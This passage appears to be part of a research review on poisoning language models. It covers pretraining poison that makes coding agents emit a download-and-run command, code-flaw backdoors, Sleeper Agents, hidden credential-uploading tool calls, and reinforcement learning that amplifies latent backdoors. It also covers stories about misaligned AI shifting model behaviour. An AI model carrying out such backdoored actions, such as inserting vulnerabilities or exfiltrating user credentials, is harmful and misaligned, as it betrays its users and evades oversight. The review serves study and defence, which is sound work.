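The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. In the main experiments, the team trained each model for one pass over the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages, and poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. The payload was always the same command, which downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The model only has to reproduce a fixed line of text, but the attacker can make the script do many kinds of damage.

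Post-training used only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 144,000 examples. A little under half taught the model to use a command line, and the rest were general conversations and safe replies. Preference training then used 9,369 pairs of replies. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could grade. Zhang and colleagues did not include this stage in their chatbot experiments, so this is a harder test of whether poisoning survives post-training.

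The training was still light by commercial standards. Pretraining the largest model took four and a half days on 16 graphics processors, and all of its post-training took about 17 hours on eight or fewer. The finished agents also do less than a commercial coding agent. Because the reinforcement learning allowed them only one turn per task, they turn a request into a command rather than working through a long job. They did this as accurately as an agent trained without poison.

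### How often the command appeared

The main success rates are the percentages of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. The researchers searched the agent's output for the command instead of running the command. An AI judge then read a sample of the matches and found that at least 93% would have worked as written.

Hu and colleagues also report the share of single attempts that contained the command. This share is closer to one user's risk from one request, since an agent normally answers a request once. The table gives averages over three training runs. The "ordinary" trigger is any file path containing a certain company's name, and the "rare" trigger is an unusual string. The last column is based on single attempts, and the others are based on prompts.

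| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
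| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The largest agent produced the harmful command in about half of attempts with the ordinary trigger and about one in 55 with the rare trigger. The 10.5% figure makes this hard to see.

The rare trigger's successes were also concentrated on certain prompts. In the best of the three runs, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command in 4.0% of attempts. Only 20.0% of prompts had at least one success in 32 attempts, compared with the roughly 73% expected if every prompt had the same 4.0% chance. On the prompts that did work, the command appeared in about a fifth of attempts. An attacker who could learn which prompts work would therefore succeed much more often than the 4.0% average.

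Fine-tuning on clean data raised the attack's success rate in every row, and the two later stages changed it little. The average of 30.2% right after pretraining comes almost entirely from one run, which was already at 85.0%, while the other two were at 1.3% and about 4%. All three ended between 87.9% and 96.7%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's final results varied much more, from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs with the same amount of poison and the same trigger. The result of a single run is therefore a poor predictor of the next.

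The attack's success rate in the finished agents rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, though they say they could not afford to test this. They tested only three sizes, too few to extrapolate from with much confidence. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so the smallest got 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. The experiment can't separate the effect of this ratio from the effect of size.

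### Why the two triggers are hard to compare

The researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, which may explain the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. A rare string should otherwise be the easier trigger to plant, since clean text never contradicts it.

The test of the ordinary trigger used 995 requests to set up a computer system, each containing a matching file path. Downloading and running a script is a common way to set up a system, so the planted command was a plausible answer even without the trigger. The test of the rare trigger used 1,000 unrelated tasks, such as finding files or checking disk space, and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The trigger string appeared in surrounding text, such as a chat message or a log excerpt, and the attack succeeded only if the agent produced a command unrelated to the user's request. Putting the string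 at a random point in the request instead made little difference (12.5% for the largest model). Nobody has tested both triggers on the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the triggers themselves.

The attacks also differ in who supplies the trigger. An attacker who uses a rare string must get it in front of the agent, for instance by planting it in a message the agent will read. Users supply the ordinary trigger themselves whenever they work with the company's files. That trigger is ordinary in the sense that it is inconspicuous to users, but the company's file paths may still be scarce in web text, in which case the clean corpus would do little to weaken the association.

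In the team's tests, the agents almost never produced the harmful command without the trigger. On 300 command-line requests without a trigger, no poisoned model produced it after post-training. On the rare-trigger tasks with the string removed or replaced by a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. The appendix describes no equivalent test for the setup requests, with the company's path removed or replaced by another company's. It is therefore less certain that the more successful trigger worked only through the company's name and not partly through the kind of request.

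### Stating a rule and showing it

The results above all come from declaration documents, which state the rule in prose. Demonstration documents, which here are transcripts of an agent at work, had hardly any effect at the same 0.1% of tokens. With the ordinary trigger, the largest agent trained on demonstrations produced the command on 3.2% of prompts and in 0.1% of single attempts, compared with 92.7% and 50.9% for declarations. With the rare trigger, the rate for demonstrations stayed below 1% at every size and stage.

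This is a problem for anyone who filters training data, because a paragraph of prose about software is harder to spot in a web corpus than a transcript of an agent running a strange command. Disguising the attack as prose apparently does not weaken its effect.

Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing a response pattern, which clean post-training can overwrite, from a belief, which the model can later use in any format. They consider synthetic document fine-tuning the closest parallel.

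The explanation is plausible, but their own figures don't show the behavior becoming established and then being overwritten. With demonstrations and the ordinary trigger, the largest model's accuracy was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end. Perhaps the model learned the pattern in pretraining but could not show it because it did not yet know the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning would then have taught the format and erased the pattern in one step. Or perhaps the model never learned the pattern. Testing the pretrained model in the poison's format would help to decide between these. The failed compliance attack of Zhang and colleagues raised the same question.

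Even when transcripts and prose about the command make up equal shares of the training tokens, the transcripts may contain the command fewer times, because many of their tokens cover the task around it.

The idea that statements can steer a model predates this attack. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 on conversations in which an assistant always refused to give medical advice, and added plain statements that questions about certain body parts should be answered. For those body parts, the statements multiplied the odds of an answer by about 1.8, a real effect but too small to matter in practice. In a related task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. Hu, Wright and colleagues, a separate team at Anthropic, found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that discuss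 a model's tendency to game its tests, without showing examples, can make the model game them more or less often.

The agent experiments show a far larger effect and a much steeper rise with size. One likely reason is that their clean data presumably contained few or no examples of a normal response to the trigger, so little or nothing opposed the planted rule. Meinke and Evans, by contrast, designed their conversations to oppose the statements.

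In a later experiment, a small amount of contrary fine-tuning data largely undid what mid-training had taught. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used 190 million tokens of mid-training documents to teach a model that ship dispatchers follow a certain charter, even at the expense of profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 dispatching decisions that were consistent with both following the charter and pursuing profit. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning decisions with ones that put profit first, the rate fell to 13%.

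In conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally often, but what the documents had taught no longer governed what the model did. So a planted "belief" can survive post-training even when the behavior does not, and the persistence that Hu and colleagues found may depend on post-training data that happens not to include the trigger. An attacker can count on that if the trigger is an invented string, but it is riskier to assume for a real company's file paths, since a developer's own coding examples might include some.

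Statements also don't always work better than demonstrations. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning to see whether mid-training alone could teach them. Mid-training raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. When the mid-training documents only described the two rules, without showing dispatchers applying them, compliance rose less in both models.

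O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found the same ranking with a 120-billion-parameter model. They wanted to teach it that AI systems misbehave only in a specially marked setting, so that later training on dangerous advice in that setting would not cause misbehavior elsewhere. Documents with examples of the misbehavior confined it better than documents that only described it. The comparison is confounded, though, because the documents with examples also included commentary explaining the rule, and the descriptive corpus was about half as large, so it had to be repeated more than twice to fill the same training budget.

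These results can be reconciled if declarations work better for some behaviors and examples for others. A sentence can state a fixed command completely, so a model that remembers the sentence can produce the command. Applying a rule to a new cargo dispute, or giving dangerous advice that sounds reasonable, takes judgment that is easier to convey through examples. If so, the advantage of declarations may be largest for the simplest payloads, and an attacker who wants subtler behavior could not rely on it. No pretraining experiment has yet compared declarations with examples on a behavior that requires judgment.

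### The same amount of text as the gibberish attack

Hu and colleagues also lowered the amount of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger. At their lowest rate in this series, 0.0005%, the poison came to about as much text as Souly and colleagues needed to plant gibberish reliably, but the effect was very different:

| | Gibberish | Agent command |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
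| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 500,000 |
| Corpus | 12 to 260 billion tokens, depending on model size | 100 billion tokens |
| What counts as success | Any sufficiently improbable text | One exact command |
| When measured | At the end of pretraining | After all of post-training |
| Training runs | Three per model size | One |
| Result | Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every size | Command on 1.4% of prompts |

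The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 prompts. The rate per attempt was 0.07%, or about 22 of 32,000 attempts. The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, though unreliable.

A rise in perplexity cannot be converted into a share of prompts, but it is still possible to consider which attack each difference between the experiments favors. Allowing 32 attempts favors the agent attack. Document length does too, if what matters is how many separate times the model trains on the poison. Each update of the agent model's weights covered about 786,000 tokens, so a poisoned document appeared roughly once in every 50 updates, almost always alone. The agent model therefore trained on the backdoor on about 2,500 separate occasions, ten times as many as the gibberish models.

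The payload, however, makes a harmful command harder to install than gibberish. The model has to reproduce the command exactly, since one wrong character in a web address makes it useless, whereas any nonsense counts as gibberish. Most of a declaration document is also prose around the command, so the same number of tokens contains less of the payload.

Nothing suggests that post-training weakened this backdoor. The success rate was 0.1% after pretraining, 0.6% after fine-tuning, 0.3% after preference training and 1.4% at the end. A stronger backdoor could have gone undetected after pretraining, because the model did not yet know the conversation format. These figures are also uncertain because they come from a single run, and results varied widely between runs at the higher dose.

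The comparison is decent evidence that an exact command takes more poison than gibberish, but it doesn't show how much more. Hu and colleagues describe their main dose of 0.1% as small, but at 200 tokens per document it is about 500,000 documents. That is 2,000 times the number in the fixed-count result, and nearly 240 times as much text. An agent produced the command in half of single attempts only at this dose, and only with the ordinary trigger. The team tried just one other dose with that trigger and model size, 250 documents, and got no successes, so the number needed for a dependable attack could lie anywhere between the two. If it takes 500,000, an outsider would have to post on nearly 400 million pages, based on the estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

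### Whether the number stays constant

The main experiments and the series with less poison all used a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Because the corpus size was fixed, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the corpus rose and fell together, and the results can't show which of them mattered.

The series is also too noisy to show how success depends on the dose. With 50,000 documents, the finished agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts, fewer than the 1.4% with 2,500. The order was the same when the trigger appeared at a random point in the request (0.4% against 1.7%), which suggests that the gap reflects a difference between the two trained models and not just chance in sampling their output. Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to having one run per dose. For the 0.1% end of the series, they used the best of their three main runs, which had a success rate of 20.0%.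 Using the worst, at 3.8%, would have made the drop look much less sharp.

An appendix describes further single runs that varied both corpus size and model size. Five of these runs used 250 poisoned documents, with corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, and none of the finished agents produced the command. So the well-known figure of 250 documents was not enough for this behavior, although these documents are short, and 250 of them hold only about an eighth as much text as 250 of the gibberish ones. With 2,500 documents, the two smaller models produced the command on at most 0.1% of prompts.

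The runs with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger come closest to a test of constancy:

| Parameters | Corpus | Poisoning rate | Prompts with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results in the table don't fit a simple effect of either the share or the number of poisoned documents. If the share decided the outcome, success should fall down the table, unless larger models made up for the dilution. If only the number mattered, the results should be similar, or rise with model size as in the main experiments. The middle result is also odd because the same size of model averaged only 4.0% over three runs, with a best run of 9.4%, when trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens, which is ten times the number and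 four times the share. Chance differences between runs, or something about the longer training, evidently had more effect than a tenfold difference in poison.

A proper test would hold the model size and the number of poisoned documents fixed, vary only the corpus, and repeat each run several times. Until someone does this, constancy remains unproven for agent commands. The support for it in *SilentCall* comes from fine-tuning on thousands of examples, not from pretraining on billions of tokens of unrelated text.

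### One memorized line

The trigger could generalize to new file paths, but the payload was the same string in every poisoned document and every successful attack. A fixed payload makes the backdoor easier to stop once someone has noticed it, because a monitor can block a known command or web address before the agent uses it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions this way and restricting what agents may do, since developers can't be sure that their web data are clean.

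They leave open whether an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the machine the agent is running on, or triggers that depend on a combination of circumstances. They worry most about a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. To do that, the model would have to retain an instruction, interpret the code, and create a weakness that a reviewer would miss. The poison might only have to supply the instruction, since a capable model can already do the rest. But the experiments can't show whether a model would follow such an instruction as dependably as it repeats a memorized line, and still do so after post-training.

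## Flawed code and tool misuse planted in later training

Training a model to insert a different subtle flaw in each program is harder than training it to insert one fixed command. The model has to recognize when a flaw would help the attacker, design one that fits the program, and do the rest of the job well enough that the user keeps the code. Suppose an attacker wants to weaken the login system of every hospital whose programmers use a certain coding agent. In one system the useful flaw might be a session that never expires, and in another a permission check that runs too late. No single line would work in both, so the attacker has to train the model to apply its general programming skill to sabotage, rather than just to repeat a payload.

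In most experiments on planted code flaws and tool misuse, researchers poisoned fine-tuning rather than pretraining. These experiments show whether a model can learn a behavior, how reliably the behavior stays off without its trigger, and how further training affects it. But they can't establish how many poisoned documents it would take to plant the behavior in pretraining, because a model at the fine-tuning stage already knows how to program, the poison often makes up a large share of the data, and much less training follows. In several of the studies, the attacker also trains and publishes the whole model, which gives them far more control than someone who posts text on the web.

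### Insecure settings in code suggestions

Research on planted code flaws began with autocompleters, programs that suggest the next few words as a programmer types. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned two of them in *You Autocomplete Me*. One was based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The other was Pythia, which ran in a Microsoft code editor and is unrelated to the Pythia models in the German-switching experiments.

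The researchers planted three flaws: an encryption mode that reveals repeated patterns in the data, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and too few rounds of computation when turning a password into a key. Ordinary software libraries accept all three settings, so the program still runs. It is also easy to detect when to insert a flawed setting, because the programmer has just typed the library call that needs it.

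One attack on the GPT-2 autocompleter raised the share of cases in which its top suggestion was the weak encryption mode from 0% to 100%. A narrower version, aimed at a single software project, raised that share from 0% to 73% inside the project, and the model almost never put the weak mode first in other projects. The model identified the targeted project by distinctive text in its files.

Schuster and colleagues tested only the three settings. They mention other flaws an attacker might choose, such as loops that run one step too far or memory released too early, but those would depend much more on the surrounding program.

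Later attacks on code suggestions mostly change how the attacker disguises the poison, and still plant known flaws. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) ran eight published attacks to test a method for tracing a bad suggestion back to the training examples that caused it. Every attack planted an unsafe use of one of three common Python libraries. For seven of the attacks, the researchers mixed 20 poisoned examples each with 80,000 clean files, so poison made up 0.025% of the examples. The eighth needed seven variants of each example, or 140 in total.

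Gao and colleagues' setup doesn't establish that just 20 examples make a flaw appear dependably, because they needed only enough bad suggestions to have something to trace. Their tracing method also relies on the assumption that a bad suggestion resembles the examples the model learned it from, which is reasonable for a copied flaw but less certain for one the model designs itself.

Preference training can also plant an insecure setting. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), the attacker is an ordinary user who rates a chatbot's replies, and the developer trains on those ratings. The poisoned ratings favored code that skips a security check when connecting to a sensitive service. In open-ended programming tasks, the trained model skipped the check in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. The paper describes the attack as a bias toward an insecure default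 that adds no new exploit logic.

*Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing poisoned models, includes a case study with a more destructive payload. When the trigger is present, the model writes a fixed harmful snippet and then correct code for the user's request. The program still does its job, which is one requirement of sabotage, but a programmer who reads the code can see that the snippet has nothing to do with the task.

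### Code flaws that depend on the year

In the Sleeper Agents experiments, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and others came closer to planting flaws fitted to the task. They trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt stated one year and normal code when it stated another. The vulnerabilities differed from request to request, so the model had to do more than choose a memorized setting. Real sabotage would still be harder, because any insecure code counted as success in the experiments, even if a reviewer would have noticed the flaw or the attacker couldn't have used it.

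The backdoor survived safety training. One method, reinforcement learning, rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies, and in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often afterward. Hubinger and colleagues considered two explanations for the increase, chance and the model's improved ability to write code. The backdoor's survival became the standard evidence that ordinary safety training can leave a backdoor in place.

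Later work supports that conclusion for reinforcement learning but not for every kind of clean training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models that, when triggered, made them issue a fixed command to upload a file of passwords and keys. They then gave the models clean training, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 fine-tuning updates on successful software repairs followed by reinforcement learning on software tasks. The table gives the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the model issued the command.

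| Parameters | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the behavior, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. A one-point difference in the table is a single test case. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at 2%. Zhan and colleagues don't know why the rate rose or whether it would do so again. None of the models issued the command in 100 matching cases without the trigger.

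The clean fine-tuning may have been so effective because it used the same kind of task as the poison. Safety training on general conversations has less to do with code, so it is less likely to overwrite a model's coding behavior. If this is right, a coding backdoor from pretraining would be most likely to be removed when the developer trains the model to write code or work as an agent. Hu and colleagues' model produced the agent command more often during such training, but it was learning the conversation format for the first time.

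Survival did not increase steadily with model size either. It was lowest in the 30-billion-parameter model, but that model's size is hard to compare with the others because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

A defense aimed at the backdoor itself can do better than general safety training. Easley and Farquhar (2026) tested one in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, using the insecure-code backdoor from Sleeper Agents in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. Their method trains a model to interpret a harmful instruction internally as if it were a similar harmless one. The defender first plants a second, known backdoor with the same kind of harmful effect, then uses the method to remove it, which also removes the unknown one. Afterward, the model's code was about as secure as that of a model that had never had a backdoor. Two other methods made little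 progress against the backdoor.

To use this method, the defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to guess the kind of harm. Insecure code is an easy guess for a coding model, but the method would be harder to apply if the defender had to anticipate every goal an attacker might have.

Searching for a fixed output can overstate how well a defense works. A simpler Sleeper Agents backdoor makes the model produce a fixed hateful phrase, and an earlier defense appeared to disrupt it when replies were scored automatically. But when Easley and Farquhar read the replies, they found that the model sometimes expressed the same thing in other words. This kind of search can't be used for flaws that differ in every program, because they have no fixed output.

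### Keeping the agent useful

Poisoned fine-tuning can also make an agent much worse at its job, which a sabotaged agent still has to do well. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of 300 software problems before they planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterward. Clean training did not restore its performance, and it ended at 4.7%. The two smaller models went from solving none of the problems to solving 2.7% and 4.3% after the poisoned training, which included normal examples of an agent at work.

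In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict. A coding agent may read files, run programs and make edits over many steps before the trigger appears. It has to keep its reasoning coherent, act at the right moment, and then in many cases return to the original task. The researchers planted three kinds of harmful tool call, which stole data, altered it or made it unavailable. They tested two open models in three of the programs that connect a model to a user's files and tools.

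The best attack succeeded 96.2% of the time, but fine-tuning on poisoned data lowered the agents' general coding performance. A short period of reinforcement learning on coding tasks restored that performance without removing the backdoor, and some of the final agents scored higher than the unpoisoned originals. Syros and colleagues conclude that backdooring a coding agent requires a more complicated attack than backdooring a chatbot.

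Some of this difficulty comes from fine-tuning itself. Syros and colleagues cite work in which even clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores on agent tasks by about five points. In the hidden tool-call experiments in *SilentCall*, the larger poisoned models lost 6 to 8 points on one test of tool use, and a control model fine-tuned on the same conversations without the poison lost about as much.

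Pretraining poison might avoid this drawback, because it is a tiny part of the corpus and the model learns to program from the rest. Hu and colleagues' finished agents were as accurate on ordinary tasks as clean ones. The harder parts of sabotage would then be choosing the moment and designing the flaw. *Kerkoporta* doesn't test whether a model can design the flaw, since the attacker chose each harmful call in advance.

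### The number of examples for a hidden tool call

*SilentCall* has the most detailed measurements of how much poison a tool-using agent needs. The attack is triggered when the date in the agent's instructions reaches a chosen year. The agent then makes the tool call that the user's request requires and another that uploads the user's credentials. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, two Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did this on at least 99.6% of triggered requests. At the most predictable output setting, their replies never mentioned the upload, while an unmodified model shown the same call and its result mentioned it more than 90% of the time. A monitor that checked every tool call before it ran caught all of the uploads and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls.

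To find out how many poisoned examples this takes, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. In these runs, installing it took at least 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Success showed no steady trend with the share of poison.

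Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random starting point of the training run. Four runs with the same amount of data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training errors were nearly identical. A developer could not have told from the training error alone which of the four had learned the backdoor.

Constancy therefore held in these experiments, in the sense that additional clean examples did not protect the model. The number itself was much higher than for simpler behaviors that other researchers planted through fine-tuning:

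| Study | Planted behavior | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Unsafe use of a library | 20 | 80,000 | Enough bad suggestions to trace |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | 50 to 90 | Roughly 1,000 to 100,000 | 80% of triggered prompts |
| *SilentCall* | Extra tool call | About 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 | At least 90% of triggered requests, in many runs |

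The payload probably explains only part of the increase from 90 to 1,000. The studies used different models and training settings, and Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate could by itself raise the number more than fourfold. The *SilentCall* trigger is also harder to learn than an unusual string, because the clean and poisoned conversations contain the same requests and differ only in the year stated in the model's instructions. An experiment that changed only the payload would show how much of the increase the payload causes.

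The evidence that a constant number of poisoned examples suffices is also narrower than the number of runs suggests, because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Even with the most clean data, 750 poisoned examples made up 19% of the total, so every successful run had at least roughly that share. In a pretraining corpus, the share would be thousands of times smaller.

Clean data also kept the backdoor tied to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor made the upload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The rest often made the upload without the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to notice.

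Clean data brought out a planted behavior in the *Homeopathic Learning* experiments. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming example from the same work. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on coding tasks after an instruction to care only about passing the grader. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned replies to 7% of test prompts containing that instruction, about the same rate as before training. Training with four clean examples for every poisoned one raised the rate to 16%, but did not change the rate for prompts with a normal instruction.

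The *SilentCall* payload was a single fixed command. To insert a flaw fitted to each program, a model would also have to design something new each time, which none of the 161 runs required. The experiments give a reason to expect that more demanding behaviors take more poison, but no basis for estimating how much more.

### Rewards that strengthen a planted behavior

Reinforcement learning had little effect on most of these backdoors because they neither raised nor lowered the model's reward. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, studied a behavior that raises it. Poisoned fine-tuning taught two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to call an outside service that the attacker controls. The service always answers correctly, so an agent that calls it earns a higher reward than one that works out its own answer.

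Directly after fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 0% to 0.2% of the time. The developer's reinforcement learning then raised the success rate to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on inputs held out for evaluation. The attacker did not tamper with the reinforcement learning data, the reward or the training program.

A simplified calculation shows how so small a rate can grow. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent calls the service, $R_1$ its average reward when it does and $R_0$ its average reward when it doesn't. The agent's overall average is

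$$J = pR_1 + (1-p)R_0.$$

If one adjustable number $\theta$ sets the log-odds of a call, training pushes $\theta$ in proportion to

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0).$$

As long as calling the service earns more reward, training makes the call more likely. The probability grows slowly at first because the agent almost never makes the call and so rarely collects the reward. Growth then accelerates, since the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.002 at $p = 0.2\%$ and 0.25 at 50%, or 125 times as large. A behavior with a probability of exactly zero would never start to grow, but a test with no successes can't show whether the probability is zero or just very small.

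The same formula explains the steadier results elsewhere. Uploading a file of passwords doesn't help an agent repair software, so $R_1$ and $R_0$ are about equal and the push is close to zero. That fits the nearly unchanged rates that Zhan and colleagues measured. The rate of subtle code flaws would probably also stay about the same if the grader only runs the program's tests, because a flawed program would pass just as a sound one does. A flaw lowers the reward if it breaks the tests or if the grader has a security check that detects it.

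A low success rate in other studies may therefore not mean that an attack failed. An evaluator who tested Zhang's models after fine-tuning would have concluded that the attack had failed. A small number of poisoned pretraining documents might likewise leave a tendency too weak to matter until later rewards strengthen it. This is only a possibility so far, because Zhang planted the behavior through fine-tuning. It would also apply only to behaviors that happen to improve the agent's score.

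The service's answers during reinforcement learning could also give the model biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that remained in the finished model even when it made no tool calls. The attacker did not have to write these biases into the poisoned examples, because the model learned them later from the service's answers.

Standard guard models did not flag the problem, and when language models acted as auditors, only 4.5% of their warnings were correct. Zhang recommends watching how a model behaves during and after reinforcement learning. The attack also depends on the agent reaching the attacker's service during training, so blocking unapproved outside connections at that stage would remove the reward that strengthens the behavior.

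## Changes of character from stories about AI and from narrow examples

A planted command or code flaw affects one kind of task. An attacker with larger aims might prefer to change a model's general conduct, making it more willing to deceive people or resist correction in any task. Such a change has no trigger and no fixed output. The evidence is mixed on whether it takes far more poison than a narrow behavior does. The main pretraining study used a great deal of text, and the lasting harm was modest. But in fine-tuning experiments, a few hundred narrow examples have been enough to make a model misbehave broadly.

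### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or turn on people. A model might learn from them that AI systems tend to behave this way, then do the same when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested it by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and mid-training them on another 50 billion. The models differed mainly in what their training text contained about AI.

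The researchers had other language models write documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction passages, in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses a good or bad course of action. In the main runs, these documents made up about 1% of both stages, or 5.5 billion tokens in total. In other runs, they added only 500 million tokens, either during mid-training or in a short extra stage after it.

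They measured misalignment with 4,174 questions that each offer two courses of action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the bad option, averaged over eight ways of presenting them. The table gives the rates for the 2,671 questions on which the researchers had based the documents. In each case they told the model it was an AI.

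| Documents added | When | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Badly behaved AI | Pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Badly behaved AI | Mid-training | 500 million | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Badly behaved AI | Extra stage at the end | 500 million | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Well-behaved AI | Pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
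| Well-behaved AI | Mid-training | 500 million | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Extra stage at the end | 500 million | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Before post-training, documents about bad AI had a much larger effect when they came late, even though the late documents had only a tenth as many tokens. All the models then went through the same post-training, with over 2 million conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The two models that had trained on documents about bad AI late stayed about 6 points above the model with no added documents. Without a system prompt, the gap was about 10 points.

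The model trained on bad documents throughout ended up better behaved than the one trained with no added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They can't explain why this model's misalignment rate also fell early in mid-training, when the share of bad documents had not changed. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

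This is discouraging for an outsider, because text posted on the web ends up scattered through pretraining, the arrangement that backfired. An insider who can add documents to mid-training would do better. How much timing matters is still unsettled, though. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding first-person reflections on good values to about 10% of pretraining documents worked better than adding them only in mid-training.

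### Doubts about the questions

A model that answered at random would pick the bad option half the time. The rate of 44.7% with no added documents is close to that, so the rise to 50.8% could mean the model was guessing slightly more often rather than preferring the bad option. The rates of 67.2% and 73.5% are too high for guessing to explain.

Tice and colleagues checked the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It picked the bad option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A capable model can therefore tell the options apart, but a much weaker one may not be able to. Models made to misbehave by a different method, fine-tuning on harmful advice, also picked the bad option much more often, which is more reassuring about the questions.

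Each question in the table also had about 2,780 documents about an AI making the bad choice in a similar situation, so the models may have learned how to answer a certain type of question. To check, the researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, which were based on a textbook. Before post-training, bad documents spread throughout training had no effect on these questions (the rate was 40% with or without them), but bad documents added late in training raised the rate to 60% or 68%. The effect therefore extended beyond the dilemmas in the documents, though the same model had written both sets of questions in the same format.

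It is less clear whether the documents changed the models' character. On a standard personality test, the models differed little in traits such as agreeableness and openness, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Long stories about kindly AI companions also improved the answers much less than the documents about dilemmas did, although one set of stories ran to 880 million tokens. Tice and colleagues think the main reason for the difference may be that their documents resembled their questions.

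Picking an answer letter is also very different from carrying out a deception. The models were too weak for tests of tool use or long tasks. The researchers did not use reinforcement learning, and their safety data dealt mostly with misuse by users, not the kinds of AI misconduct in the questions. When they trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions, the misalignment rates stayed about the same.

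### Far more text than the gibberish attack

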